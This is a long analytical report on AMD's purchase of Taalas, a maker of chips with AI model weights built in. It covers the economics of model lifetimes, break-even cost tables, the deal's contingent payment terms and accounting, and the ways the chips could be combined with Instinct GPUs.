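The ratio can't hold for a small model. Meta reported using 1.46 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 8B, which would cost about $3.7 million at $2.50 an hour. A hundredth of that is $37,000, less than the cost of one mask.

Training cost is also the wrong comparison for many buyers. A company that runs an open model didn't pay to train it, and it can load new weights onto a GPU for almost nothing instead of buying new chips. Kharya's ratio is more relevant to a laboratory that trains its own models, because one percent is a small addition to the budget if it makes the model much faster to use.

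The operator can keep the servers but also loses the old cards, which have no other use. Replacing 1,000 cards at $3,000 each would cost $3 million, six times the estimated price of the masks. Taalas calls its approach a "seasonal hardware cycle" and compares it to fashion, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. Frequent replacement would bring AMD repeat sales but raise buyers' costs.

XPU.pub defends a one-year life for a chip by arguing that one Taalas chip can replace several GPUs. This is true for a service that must give every user very high speed. But for a service that can use large batches, the HC1's measured output is about the same as one busy H200's. Each discarded card would then have replaced about one GPU, which could have gone on to run other models.

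### Changes that don't need a new chip

HC1 supports LoRA adapters, which can give a model a new tone or adapt it to a narrow task but normally can't turn one release into the next. Retraining may change every weight in a model, and a typical adapter has less than one percent as many numbers as the model, so it approximates the changes poorly when the new version has learned many new things.

XPU.pub argues that Taalas chips have two further kinds of flexibility. One is a codebook, a small table of values that the chip loads when it starts. The ROM stores a position in the table instead of the weight itself. In XPU.pub's example, each 8-bit ROM entry points to one of 256 values, which the operator can change later. The other is a layer map, which sets the switches that route data between the chip's standard blocks. XPU.pub suggests that together they might let one chip run the several point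 releases that follow a major new model.

This probably overstates what a codebook can do. Changing one of the 256 values changes every weight that points to it, often millions at once, while retraining adjusts weights individually. With 3-bit weights, each codebook would have only eight values. An operator could edit the codebook to correct the scale of the weights or reduce rounding errors, but could hardly turn the old model into a retrained one. XPU.pub also concedes that the standard 4-bit format planned for HC2 may make codebooks obsolete.

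If the model is outdated only because it lacks information about recent events, the operator can put up-to-date documents in the prompt. This doesn't require changing the weights, and companies already do it with models on GPUs. On HC1, the documents would have to be short to fit in the chip's memory.

### How long customers keep a model

Bajic told TBPN that the chips make economic sense if customers keep the same model for about three months or more. He said that GPT-3.5, which OpenAI introduced in 2022, still had substantial commercial use in February 2026, and that users had complained when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. AI Central similarly argues that although laboratories release models constantly, a business that has built software around one version and tested its answers may keep it for months or years.

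Providers' retirement dates partly support this. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT 21 months later, in February 2026. Anthropic offered Claude 3 Opus for 22 months, from March 2024 to January 2026, but retired the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet after only a year. Open models can last longer because no single company can withdraw them. Groq was still selling access to Llama 3.1 8B in March 2026, 20 months after its release.

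These dates show how long a model was available, which is usually longer than it was popular. As demand for an old model falls, a provider can keep it on a few GPUs and use the rest for a newer one. Hardwired cards can't switch models, so any that the old model no longer keeps busy sit idle until the operator replaces them. People's attachment to a model is also weak evidence that they want it to be faster. Many people who missed GPT-4o liked the way it talked to them, and they would gain little from getting its answers at 17,000 tokens a second.

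The Next Platform adds that the time between major releases is getting longer, which seems to conflict with The Register's report of new models nearly every month. Both could be right if major releases are becoming rarer while smaller updates and models from new developers come out in between. Smaller updates should also concern buyers, because they too can make the model in the chip uncompetitive.

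Some customers accept a weaker model in return for speed. SemiAnalysis reports that its own staff gave up "frontier intelligence" for faster tokens for the first time, and paid considerably more for them. SemiAnalysis is a chip research firm, so it isn't a typical customer. It could also switch back to a stronger model at any time, while a company that had bought hardwired chips to serve it would still have those chips.

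The customers most willing to keep using an outdated model may be outside Taalas's chosen market. XPU.pub thinks the chips best suit embedded systems, which are computers built into other equipment and often go years without an update. But Taalas has concentrated on data centres, and Bajic told TBPN that consumer devices were a distant possibility.

### A break-even example

Harold, in *AMD buys Taalas and a very different idea about AI inference*, considers the basic economic question to be how long a model must stay stable before hardwiring it is worthwhile. A simple formula gives a rough answer:

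cost per token = (design and masks + chips + energy) ÷ tokens served before replacement.

The example uses a model that fits on one chip, and it rests on these assumptions:

- **Design and masks:** $2 million for each model, including testing. The masks make up about a quarter of this by the estimate above.
- **Chips:** 1,000 cards at $3,000 each, including a share of the server. Taalas has not published a price. A forum estimate in Hacker News' *The path to ubiquitous AI (17k tokens/sec)* of about 20 cents per square millimetre would put the bare silicon at $163. The rest covers defects, packaging, the board, the server and the seller's profit.
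- **Energy:** 250 watts per card at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $219 a year.
- **Output:** 17,000 tokens a second per card in total, with each card busy half the time.
- **Value after replacement:** nothing.

Under these assumptions, the cards generate 268 trillion tokens a year. If they last 12 months, the total cost is $2 million + $3 million + $0.22 million = $5.22 million, or 1.9 cents per million tokens.

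AI Central puts the cost of running comparable open models on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at roughly 2 cents per million tokens. If that cost never changed, the hardwired cards would break even after just under 12 months. Cards used for only six months would cost almost twice as much per token as the GPUs, while cards used for 24 months would cost about half as much.

But the cost on GPUs falls as operators move to better models and hardware. At Epoch AI's rate, 2 cents falls to 0.55 cents after six months and 0.15 cents after a year. The table compares the hardwired cards' cost with the average price of equally good answers over the same period. The last column starts at 10 cents, the price that *Taalas HC1* gives for this model on Cerebras's much faster service, and falls at the same rate.

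| Life of the cards | Hardwired cost per million tokens | Average price, starting at 2 cents | Average price, starting at 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.8 cents | 1.1 cents | 5.6 cents |
| 12 months | 1.9 cents | 0.7 cents | 3.6 cents |
| 24 months | 1.0 cent | 0.4 cents | 1.9 cents |

At the GPU price, the hardwired cards lose money in every row. Using them for longer doesn't make them profitable, because the later tokens sell for so little. All the tokens the cards could ever produce would sell for about $2.1 million, while the design and the cards cost $5 million upfront. After about 15 months, the electricity alone would cost more per token than the full price of a GPU token of equal quality.

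Even if prices fell only threefold a year, more slowly than Epoch AI estimates, the cards would never recover their cost at GPU prices. At the 13-fold rate, they could recover it if each produced about two and a half times as many tokens, which might be possible if HC1 can serve several users at full speed. Prices may also fall more slowly for customers tied to a particular model, because they can't use a cheaper alternative until they have tested it.

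At Cerebras's price, the cards make money in every row. If the operator replaced them after three months, they would nearly break even, with a cost of 7.5 cents per million tokens and an average price of 7.4 cents. Bajic's three-month minimum is therefore plausible for customers who will pay for speed. Groq charges 6 cents, according to AI Central. At that starting price, the cards would lose money if the operator replaced them after six months and make a small profit if it replaced them after 12.

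Large volume is just as important. An operator with enough work for only 100 cards would still pay $2 million for the design and masks, so its cost over 12 months would be 8.7 cents per million tokens instead of 1.9. With 10,000 cards, it would be 1.3 cents. Hardwiring therefore suits a popular model whose users want fast responses. A company with a specialised model and a few thousand users would do better to rent a GPU or a Cerebras system.

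### Who can supply the model

Taalas can't build a chip without a model's weights, so the model's owner must either publish them, as Meta did with Llama, or order the chip itself. A business that uses a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic can't order a chip with that model built in.

Taalas started with open models, partly because it didn't need to negotiate to use them. Bajic chose Llama because it was small and available. The Next Platform speculates that Anthropic, OpenAI and perhaps Google could later order chips for their own models. The Next Web expects the buyers to be large laboratories and inference providers, which sell access to models.

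An AI laboratory would be the best-informed buyer because it knows when it plans to replace each model. It could order chips before releasing a model, so that they arrive closer to the release. It can also move its users onto the hardwired version, while an inference provider depends on customers continuing to choose the same open model. Harold notes that Taalas, as an independent company, had to pick the right model, find enough customers and hope the model still mattered when the chips arrived. As part of AMD, Taalas can leave models that change often to AMD's GPUs.

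The owner of a closed model would have to trust the chip designer and the factory with the masks, and would also have to protect the finished chips. Commenters on Hacker News have discussed whether someone could extract the weights from one. The owner could reduce this risk by keeping all the chips in its own data centres, but would still have to guard them and destroy them after use.

Hardwired chips could also make developers less willing to publish weights. *The Taalas Proposition* (losnappas, 2026) points out that after one company spends heavily on training a model, another could run it on cheaper hardware and charge less. GPU-based providers already do this with open models, but a large cost advantage would increase the pressure on developers. If developers responded by keeping their best models closed, inference providers would have fewer good models to put into chips.

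### When the weights contain a fault

Sometimes a company has to fix a fault in a model, such as repeating private information from its training data or reliably giving dangerous instructions in response to a certain type of prompt. A post on DEV Community notes that if developers discover such a fault after the model is in hardware, even a two-month wait for new chips is much slower than loading a corrected version onto GPUs the same afternoon.

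One option for the owner of a hardwired chip is to train an adapter that steers the model away from bad behaviour, which could take days instead of months. But the faulty weights stay in the chip, and an attacker may find a prompt that gets around the adapter.

A filter outside the chip can check prompts and answers and block the harmful ones. If a second model of the same size does this on an H200, it takes about 16 milliseconds to read a 1,000-token answer, compared with the 59 HC1 takes to write it, so the user would barely notice the delay. But the operator has to pay for the GPU, and the filter can only reject a bad answer or ask for another, not make the model give a good one.

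Only a new chip removes the fault itself, and the operator has to run the service some other way for at least two months while waiting for one. A cautious operator would therefore keep enough GPUs available to run a corrected version of the model, or arrange to rent them at short notice. For a medical or legal service, where a single serious error could force the operator to withdraw the model, these GPUs might have to handle all of the traffic. Their cost would be added to the figures in the break-even example.

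## What did AMD agree to pay, and when?

AMD agreed to pay up to about $2.9 billion for Taalas, in cash and stock. It owes about $1.5 billion of that regardless of what happens after the sale, and the remaining $1.4 billion or so depends on later conditions. AMD announced the agreement on 6 August 2026 without giving the price, disclosed the price in a quarterly report in November, and announced on 17 November that the purchase was complete.

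### From agreement to completion

AMD said in its August release that it had reached a "definitive agreement", a binding contract, so the two companies had already settled the terms. The release did not give a price. *US chip giant AMD to acquire Taalas* (Nichols, 2026) reported the same day that the terms were undisclosed and that the deal still needed regulatory approval.

AMD could leave out the price because American securities rules require a listed company to publish a contract's terms within days only if the contract is material, meaning important enough to affect an investor's decision. AMD had $84 billion in assets at the end of June and presumably judged that the Taalas deal was not material. Verdict (2026) notes that AMD had reported its second-quarter results earlier in the same week, so its next quarterly report was three months away.

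That next report covered the quarter ending 26 September. According to 박, it valued the deal at about $2.9 billion, including up to about $1.4 billion that depends on conditions. AMD had signed the deal but not completed it by the end of that quarter, so the figure is the agreed price. The final accounting should come in AMD's annual report for the year ending 26 December 2026.

AMD completed the purchase 103 days after announcing it. In its release, AMD said the deal was subject to "customary closing conditions and regulatory approvals" but named no authority. AMD probably had to notify the Canadian government, because the Investment Canada Act requires this of foreign companies that take control of a Canadian business and, for larger deals, requires them to seek approval. Competition authorities may also have looked at the deal, though they had little obvious reason to object, since AMD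 was a distant second to Nvidia in AI chips and Taalas was a startup with one chip and few if any sales. The short wait suggests that no authority opened a long investigation.

### Why "up to $2.9 billion" is the accurate figure

AMD agreed to pay about $1.5 billion for Taalas, plus conditional payments that could bring the total to about $2.9 billion. The headline of Webrazzi's *AMD, yapay zeka çipi girişimi Taalas'ı yaklaşık 2,9 milyar dolara satın aldı* (2026) gives that maximum as the purchase price.

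Both published figures are rounded, so the fixed part of the price can only be estimated. If the total is between $2.85 billion and $2.95 billion and the conditional part is between $1.35 billion and $1.45 billion, the fixed part is between $1.4 billion and $1.6 billion. Based on the rounded figures, the conditional part is 48 percent of the total, though it could be a point or two higher or lower.

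The full $2.9 billion price is described as "cash and stock", with no breakdown between the two and no details of the conditions or their deadlines. The conditional part could therefore be paid in cash, stock or both.

The form of payment matters more to the sellers than to AMD. EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026) reports that AMD's shares fell 10.88 percent on 30 October, to close at $504.80, and 7.52 percent on 2 November, to close at $466.84. Over those two trading days the shares lost almost 18 percent. If the contract fixed the number of shares in August, the sellers bore that loss on any part of the price due in stock. If it fixed a dollar amount, AMD had to issue more shares to make up the difference.

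### Why buyers make part of a price conditional

A conditional payment can settle a disagreement about what a company is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Taalas is worth $3 billion to AMD if its second-generation chip works and $1.5 billion if it doesn't. AMD puts the chance of success at 40 percent, which makes the company worth $2.1 billion on average. The founders put it at 90 percent and refuse to sell for less than $2.7 billion, so no fixed price satisfies both sides.

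Now suppose AMD offers $1.5 billion at once and another $1.4 billion if the chip works. AMD, which gives the chip a 40% chance of working, expects to pay $1.5 billion + 0.4 × $1.4 billion = $2.06 billion, just under what it thinks the company is worth. The founders, who put the chance at 90%, expect to receive $1.5 billion + 0.9 × $1.4 billion = $2.76 billion, which is above their minimum. The two sides can therefore sign while still disagreeing about the chip. The founders' willingness to accept these terms is also evidence that they believe in the chip, because a seller who doubted it would hold out for more money at the start.

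The other common purpose is to keep employees from leaving. Taalas had about 25 employees in February, and much of what AMD bought is their knowledge of how to design hardwired chips by hand. If they could collect the full price and leave the next day, AMD might have only patents and drawings that few of its own engineers could use.

Conditional payments have drawbacks too. After the sale AMD controls the budget, the staff and the factory orders, so the sellers may miss a target because of AMD's decisions. Buyers and sellers often go to court over this. Engineers paid to finish a chip by a certain date also have a reason to choose a model that is easy to build in, even if customers would prefer another.

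AMD recently sold a business under such an arrangement. According to AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter that ended in June, it sold a server-manufacturing business to Sanmina, an American electronics manufacturer, in October 2025. The price was $2.4 billion in cash, before adjustments, plus some Sanmina shares. AMD can receive up to $450 million more if the business meets certain conditions through 2028, and it listed $348 million of that as an asset in June.

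### Purchase price or pay

Under American accounting rules, a conditional payment is part of the purchase price if the sellers receive it even if they have left the company. If a seller forfeits the payment by leaving, it counts as wages for work done after the sale, even if the contract calls it part of the price.

The buyer adds the purchase price to its assets, mostly as technology and goodwill, which is the amount it paid beyond the value of the assets it can identify. At completion, it must estimate the value of the conditional part of the price, taking into account how likely it is to pay. It records wages as an expense over the period in which the employees earn them.

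Suppose $400 million of the $1.4 billion goes only to people who stay for four years, and the other $1 billion depends on a chip that AMD considers 60 percent likely to succeed. Ignoring interest, AMD would record a purchase price of $1.5 billion + $0.6 billion = $2.1 billion, and separately record $100 million in pay each year for four years. If the chip succeeded, AMD would owe the full $1 billion and would normally record the $400 million not already counted in the price as an expense. If it failed, AMD would remove the $600 million liability and report a gain, although it might also have to write down the technology.

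AMD's annual report could therefore show a purchase price well below $2.9 billion without any change to the deal. AMD puts "certain compensation charges" from acquisitions in a category called All Other, outside the results of its data-centre business, so a reader who looked only at data-centre profit would miss the part of Taalas's cost that counts as pay.

### The comparison with ZT Systems

AMD used the same structure when it bought ZT Systems, an American designer and maker of servers for large cloud companies, but the conditional part was far smaller. AMD (2024) valued that deal at $4.9 billion in cash and stock, including up to $400 million that depended on milestones after completion.

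| | ZT Systems | Taalas |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum price | $4.9 billion | about $2.9 billion |
| Conditional part, at most | $400 million | about $1.4 billion |
| Conditional share | 8 percent | 48 percent |
| Fixed part | $4.5 billion | about $1.5 billion |
| Agreement | August 2024 | August 2026 |
| Completion | March 2025 | November 2026 |

AMD could judge ZT Systems, an established supplier, by its existing business. Taalas had shown the public only one chip, and the next one had yet to appear. A buyer in that position would want to postpone more of the price, so the difference between ZT's 8 percent and Taalas's 48 percent makes sense if the conditions concern the technology. If they mainly require the engineers to stay, the higher share reflects more how few people know how to do this work. Unless the conditions are known, the share is weak evidence of how much AMD doubts the chips.

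The ZT purchase also shows that a deal's price can change between announcement and completion. AMD announced a total of $4.9 billion but recorded $4.4 billion at completion, made up of $3.2 billion in cash, $860 million in shares and $361 million for the conditional payment. Most of the drop probably came from AMD's share price. The roughly 8 million shares it issued were worth a little over $100 each at completion, compared with around $150 at the announcement. The conditional payment accounts for another $39 million, because AMD recorded its estimated value instead of the $400 million maximum.

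AMD settled the conditional payment to the ZT sellers in October 2025, seven months after completion, "upon full satisfaction of the applicable contingencies". AMD sold ZT's manufacturing business to Sanmina in the same month, which may be a coincidence. One earlier deal can't show how likely the Taalas sellers are to collect, especially if they have to deliver a new chip, which takes longer and fails more often than handing over a working business.

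### How large the price is

The table compares the price with the money Taalas had raised from investors and with several measures of AMD's size. The revenue figure comes from Blackwood (2026), *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*. The market value is the share price on 2 November multiplied by the number of shares in late July, 1.63 billion.

| Compared with | Amount | Fixed part ($1.5 billion) | Maximum ($2.9 billion) |
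|---|---|---|---|
| Money Taalas had raised | $219 million | 7 times | 13 times |
| AMD's research spending, second quarter | $2.5 billion | 59 percent | 115 percent |
| AMD's cash and short-term investments, June | $13.1 billion | 11 percent | 22 percent |
| AMD's revenue, third quarter | $13.4 billion | 11 percent | 22 percent |
| AMD's market value, 2 November | about $762 billion | 0.2 percent | 0.4 percent |

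The first row shows that even the fixed part of the price is high for a company that says it spent $30 million on its first chip. The row doesn't give the investors' return, because they owned only part of the company, and those who bought shares in February 2026 probably paid far more per share than those who had invested by 2024.

AMD also acquired any cash Taalas had left. Taalas had more than $170 million in February. If it still had $150 million at completion, the fixed part of the price was about $1.35 billion net of that cash.

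The sums are modest for AMD. The fixed part is less than eight weeks of its research spending at the second-quarter rate. AMD could surely have afforded to develop a hardwired chip itself, but Taalas needed two and a half years to produce its first, and AMD would have had to find people able to build one and design around Taalas's patents.

AMD also completed its $8.2 billion purchase of World Labs, an AI company, in November, as Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) reports. Together the two deals could cost up to $11.1 billion, or 85 percent of the cash and short-term investments AMD held in June. AMD was in no danger of running out of cash, since its operations brought in $5.3 billion in the first half of the year. But paying partly in shares and postponing nearly half the Taalas price left it with more cash to spend elsewhere.

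### The share price

Investors' reaction to the Taalas deal is nearly impossible to measure. Even if they had decided that Taalas was worthless and that AMD would have to pay the full $2.9 billion, AMD's shares would have lost only about $1.80 each, or 0.4 percent of their price on 2 November. The shares had just fallen 7.5 percent in one day, which cut AMD's market value by about $62 billion, 21 times the most it could pay for Taalas.

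Those falls can't have been a response to the Taalas price, because they came before AMD published its third-quarter results on 3 November and the quarterly report that followed. The other dates are also hard to interpret. AMD announced the agreement in the same week as its second-quarter results, so investors also had new profit figures to consider. By the time it completed the purchase in November, investors had known about the deal for three months, and AMD was also acquiring the much more expensive World Labs, whose co-founder Fei-Fei Li became AMD's chief scientist.

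## How does AMD plan to use Taalas technology with its Instinct GPUs?

AMD plans to build Taalas's technology into its future AI chips and to sell systems that combine it with Instinct GPUs. By early December 2026, it had not named a product, a release date or a customer, or explained how the two kinds of chip would share the work. Engineers could combine them in at least four ways, but the GPU would often limit the speed of the whole system. The research firm Futurum argues that AMD wanted Taalas's engineers and design process more than its chips.

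### What AMD has said

In its August release, AMD said it would "integrate the technology into its accelerator roadmap" (its schedule of future AI chips) and develop "system-level solutions" with Instinct GPUs. It also listed the existing products that the technology would complement.

Instinct is AMD's line of data-centre GPUs, which compete with Nvidia's. In its second-quarter results, AMD (2026) lists two new Instinct GPUs, the MI455X for large-scale AI and the MI430X for scientific computing. Developers use AMD's ROCm software to run AI models on Instinct GPUs. AMD's EPYC server processors run general software and pass work to the GPUs.

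Helios is the first complete rack of AI hardware that AMD has sold, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026). Chief executive Lisa Su said on the August earnings call, transcribed in StatementDog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), that it combines EPYC processors, MI450-series Instinct GPUs, AMD's Pensando networking chips and ROCm. Blackwood reports that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle already run workloads on the first Helios racks.

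AMD's customers Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta may be as valuable to Taalas as AMD's hardware, because all three train models that they could have built into chips. Su said in August that AMD was working closely with them to tune ROCm for those models. AMD can use these relationships to offer hardwired chips, though it has not said that any of the three wants one.

AMD added few details in November. On the earnings call of 3 November, Su said that Taalas brought an experienced team and specialised chips for low-latency inference, or running AI models with very short delays. According to the translated transcript in 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), AMD planned to use the technology across its whole range of products to meet growing demand for fast AI applications. Kovar's English report of the call, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (2026), also mentions no Taalas product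 or customer. 박 reports that AMD repeated the August plan when it completed the purchase two weeks later. Senior vice president Vamsi Boppana added only that customers need a variety of computing products suited to their own tasks.

It is probably too late for AMD to build Taalas's technology into its MI500 GPUs, because companies usually settle a GPU's design long before they sell it. In August Su said that AMD would launch a new rack every year, and that the 2027 version would combine MI500 GPUs with new processors called Verano. In November Su discussed the MI500 again without connecting it to Taalas. Separate Taalas cards could come sooner than a GPU with the technology built in, because HC1 already plugs into an ordinary server.

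AMD does not seem to expect large Taalas sales in 2027, however. In November it forecast that its revenue would grow by more than 80 percent that year. Su attributed the improved outlook to larger EPYC and Instinct orders and better supply.

### Prompts on the GPU, answers on the hardwired chip

AMD could give each chip the stage of inference it does best, with the GPU doing prefill and the hardwired chip doing decode. Futurum seems to suggest a similar split when it describes Taalas's chips as an answer for "the frozen, high-volume decode path", meaning decode for a heavily used model that doesn't change. AMD has not confirmed that it plans to divide the work this way.

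The GPU would load its own copy of the model, read the prompt and send the resulting KV cache to the hardwired chip. For Llama 3.1 8B, a 1,000-token prompt produces a cache of 131 megabytes. An H200, used here as an example GPU, needs about 16 milliseconds to read the prompt, and a PCI Express link needs another 2 milliseconds to move the cache. If HC1 has to read prompts one token at a time, it would take 59 milliseconds to read the same prompt.

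No user would notice the 41 milliseconds saved, but the operator would benefit because each HC1 card could spend all its time generating tokens. A card could then finish about 17 answers per second, each 1,000 tokens long, instead of eight or nine. One H200 could process prompts fast enough for three or four cards.

The GPU would need to use the same rounded weights as the chip, because Meta's original weights would produce a slightly different cache. The cache would also have to fit in HC1's small SRAM.

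For longer texts, the GPU could keep the cache in its HBM and compute attention, while the hardwired chip did the calculations that use the weights. Taalas has not said that HC1 can work this way. In Llama 3.1 8B, data for each token would have to cross between the chips twice in each of the 32 layers. At 1 microsecond per crossing, that would add 64 microseconds to the 59 that HC1 already takes per token. The speed would fall to about 8,000 tokens a second, before counting the time the GPU needs for its share of the work.

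With a very long text, the GPU's share of the work takes most of the time. At about 128,000 tokens, the cache is 17.2 GB, and an H200 needs 3.6 milliseconds to read it for every new token. The two chips together would generate about 270 tokens a second. An H200 alone would also have to read 16 GB of weights for each token, which would limit it to about 145 tokens a second. Hardwiring the weights would therefore less than double the speed at this length, whereas Taalas reports a 73-fold advantage for short texts.

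### Drafting tokens for a larger model

AMD could also use the chips together for speculative decoding, with a small model hardwired into a Taalas chip predicting the next few tokens and a large model on an Instinct GPU checking them. AMD has not confirmed this plan either.

The check takes little extra time for a single user, because the GPU reads each weight once and applies it to every guess. The large model accepts the guesses up to the first one it rejects, which it replaces with its own token. If it accepts them all, it adds one more token. In the simplest version, the result is the same text the large model would have written alone.

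This suits a hardwired chip well. HC1's heavily rounded weights would make some of its guesses worse, but not the final answer, because the large model replaces the bad guesses. The chip could also stay useful for longer, because it can keep drafting after the developer updates the large model, as long as both models divide text into the same tokens. The updated model would probably reject more of its guesses. HC1's model already uses the same tokens as the larger versions of Llama 3.1.

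Suppose a GPU with 7,000 GB of memory bandwidth a second runs a dense model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each. Every pass reads 140 GB and takes 20 milliseconds, so the GPU alone writes 50 tokens a second. Assume that the large model accepts each guess with a probability of 80 percent, provided it has accepted the earlier ones. If the small model drafts four tokens, an average round produces:

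1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.36 tokens.

The 1 is the token that the large model always supplies. The other terms are the chances that the large model accepts one, two, three and four drafted tokens in a row. HC1 drafts the four tokens in 0.24 milliseconds, so the round takes 20.24 milliseconds and the system generates 166 tokens a second.

Each extra guess in a draft adds less than the one before, because a guess counts only if all the earlier ones were right. At 80 percent acceptance, even an endless draft would produce only 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 tokens per round on average. The table shows the best draft length for several ways of running the small model. The GPU rows use the H200 speeds from the earlier comparison with HC1 and assume a separate GPU runs the small model.

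| Where the small model runs | Time per drafted token | Best draft length | Final tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No small model | | | 50 |
| GPU, 16-bit weights | 4.3 ms | 4 | 90 |
| GPU, 4-bit weights | 1.1 ms | 8 | 151 |
| HC1 | 0.059 ms | 19 | 234 |
| A chip ten times as fast as HC1 | 0.0059 ms | 29 | 248 |
| Instant drafting | 0 | Unlimited | 250 |

HC1 drafts about 18 times as fast as the GPU with 4-bit weights, but the system produces the final text only 55 percent faster. Making the drafting chip another ten times as fast would add just 6 percent, because by then nearly all the time goes to the large model's 20-millisecond passes, which faster drafting can't shorten.

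AMD would gain more from a small model trained to imitate the large one than from a faster chip. If the large model accepted 90 percent of the small model's guesses, the limit would double to 500 tokens a second. A GPU drafting with 4-bit weights would then reach 227, almost as fast as HC1 at 80 percent acceptance. At 60 percent, HC1 would reach only 121. On HC1, an adapter might provide some of the training.

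The example also assumes a single user. With 64 users, the GPU has less spare computing capacity for checking guesses. If it performs a quadrillion operations a second, each token takes 0.14 milliseconds to compute. With 19 guesses per user, each pass would process 1,280 tokens and take 179 milliseconds. Each user would get about 28 tokens a second, fewer than the 50 without drafting, even if the drafts were instant and the caches took no time to read. With four guesses per user, each would get about 75 tokens a second. Long drafts from a very fast chip are therefore useful mainly when few people share the GPU.

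HC1's limited SRAM would matter here too, because the small model needs its own cache. The small model could draft from only the last few thousand tokens of a long conversation, but its predictions would probably be less accurate.

### Routing requests, or sharing a package

A simpler system would use software called a router to send each request to a chip that holds a suitable model. Easy, frequent requests could go to a hardwired chip and the rest to GPUs. AMD could offer this without redesigning either chip, so it is the easiest combination to sell soon. In August Boppana said that customers should be able to "deploy the right compute solutions for every AI workload". That description fits routing, but AMD has not said it plans to build such a system.

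The benefit depends on how much of the work a small model can handle. A coding agent that writes 20,000 tokens on a GPU at 50 tokens a second takes 400 seconds. If the router sends half of that work to HC1, HC1 finishes its half in 0.6 seconds, but the whole task still takes just over 200 seconds. Even with 90 percent on HC1, the GPU needs 40 seconds for the rest. The router can also send a hard step to the weaker model by mistake, and correcting the result may take more time than HC1 saved. The GPUs in the same system could take over when the hardwired model becomes outdated.

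AMD could also put a hardwired chip inside the GPU's package. AMD already builds processors from chiplets, small pieces of silicon that work together as one chip. A hardwired chiplet could hold the weights while the KV cache stayed in the GPU's HBM. If each crossing inside the package took a tenth of a microsecond, the 64 crossings in the Llama example would take about 6 microseconds instead of 64. Futurum suggests a related design, a "customer-optimized quadrant of a GPU", with the rest of the GPU still programmable.

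A shared package is the hardest combination to update. When a model on a separate card becomes outdated, the operator can replace the card and keep the GPU. With a shared package, the operator must either keep the useless silicon alongside the GPU or throw away a working GPU and its expensive HBM.

Supply is another reason to start with separate cards. AMD's managers said in November that demand exceeded supply, and 东方财富网 lists wafers, HBM and advanced packaging among the limits on growth. HC1 uses no HBM and is made on an older TSMC process, so separate cards might give AMD more inference hardware to sell without using much of the supply its GPUs need. A chiplet instead would still need advanced packaging.

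AMD's phrase "system-level solutions" suggests separate chips in one system, but adding Taalas's technology to the "accelerator roadmap" could eventually mean a shared package.

### Lisa Su on GPUs and specialised chips

In July 2026, Su predicted that adaptable GPUs would keep most of the AI chip market and said that no single chip suits every task, Kwon reports. Both views fit a plan to sell Taalas's technology alongside GPUs, not as a replacement for them. AMD is taking a similar approach with Cerebras, whose chips it plans to combine with Helios.

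Su has an interest in that forecast because AMD sells GPUs, but an example from the November call supports it. She said that a single Anthropic engineer, using the company's Claude model, needed only a weekend to get Anthropic's latest model running well on racks of Instinct MI355X GPUs. Taalas aims to put a new model on a chip in two months. As AI agents get better at adapting models to GPUs, the GPU's head start with each new model will probably grow.

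Even a small share of the market could justify the price of Taalas. In August Su predicted that sales of AI accelerators for data centres would reach about $1.4 trillion a year by 2030. If hardwired chips took 5 percent of that, an illustrative figure, they would bring in $70 billion a year. AMD's total revenue was running at about $54 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026.

### Did AMD mainly buy a design process?

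Futurum calls the inference product "the cover story" and says AMD wanted Taalas for its fast method of turning a customer's model into a chip, and for the team behind that method. It does not assume that Taalas's line of chips will continue in its current form.

The best evidence for this reading is a custom GPU in the MI450 class that AMD designed with Meta, without Taalas. It is tuned to Meta's workloads but still programmable. Futurum expects AMD to do the same for more customers, which would require more engineers who can analyse a workload and design hardware for it. Boppana's remark in November about products suited to each customer's tasks also fits this reading.

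Futurum also connects the purchase to changes in how engineers design chips. Ten days before AMD announced the deal, Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, introduced AI agents, developed with Microsoft, that can do much of the design work. AMD was evaluating them for future products. Futurum expects such tools to make new designs cheaper just as AI workloads become more varied, so that companies order many more kinds of chip. It sees this already happening in AMD's processors. One new EPYC has 256 cores to fit as much work as possible into a cloud server, while another has 96 faster cores to manage the GPUs in Helios. Taalas's software, which turns a file of weights into a finished design, would be useful to a company that wanted to make many specialised chips.

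The timing is weak evidence because AMD and Taalas must have been negotiating well before the Synopsys announcement, and AMD was only evaluating the new tools. The custom Meta GPU shows that large customers want their own chips, but also that AMD could already make one without Taalas.

A bigger weakness is that the two-month target may not apply to custom GPUs. Taalas's process is fast because only two metal layers change, but a custom GPU may need different arithmetic units or more memory, which means new transistors and a new set of masks. Futurum also writes that Taalas "proved it ships silicon in two months", which contradicts its own call for the figure to be confirmed in production.

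AMD has also given the chips more importance than Futurum does. In November Su praised the team but presented the technology as a response to demand for low-latency AI, which Taalas designed its chips to provide. The price is also hard to explain by the team alone, since Taalas had about 25 employees in February and the fixed part of the price comes to about $60 million per employee. But a high price could reflect the value of the design process as easily as that of the chips.

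Futurum wrote its analysis before AMD disclosed that up to $1.4 billion of the price was conditional. AMD probably wants the chips themselves if those payments depend on finishing HC2, but Futurum's reading becomes more plausible if they depend mostly on the engineers staying. AMD may also want both, since a chip built around an AI laboratory's own model would be both a hardwired product and a custom design for one customer. Taalas's fast process would help most with such chips, because each new version of the model could reuse the same basic chip.

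## How does the deal compare with other moves in inference chips?

Nvidia, Cerebras and Etched are also trying to speed up inference, but they all keep a model's weights in rewritable memory. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired many of Groq's staff. AMD formed a partnership with Cerebras two weeks before it agreed to buy Taalas. Etched, an American startup, began with chips for particular models and then switched to a more flexible design.

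| System | Where the weights are | What the owner can change | Deal | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPX | SRAM, 500 MB per chip | The whole model | Non-exclusive licence, plus staff | In full production since August |
| AMD Helios with Cerebras | HBM for prefill, SRAM for decode | The whole model | Partnership | Cerebras systems on sale, joint service due by the end of the year |
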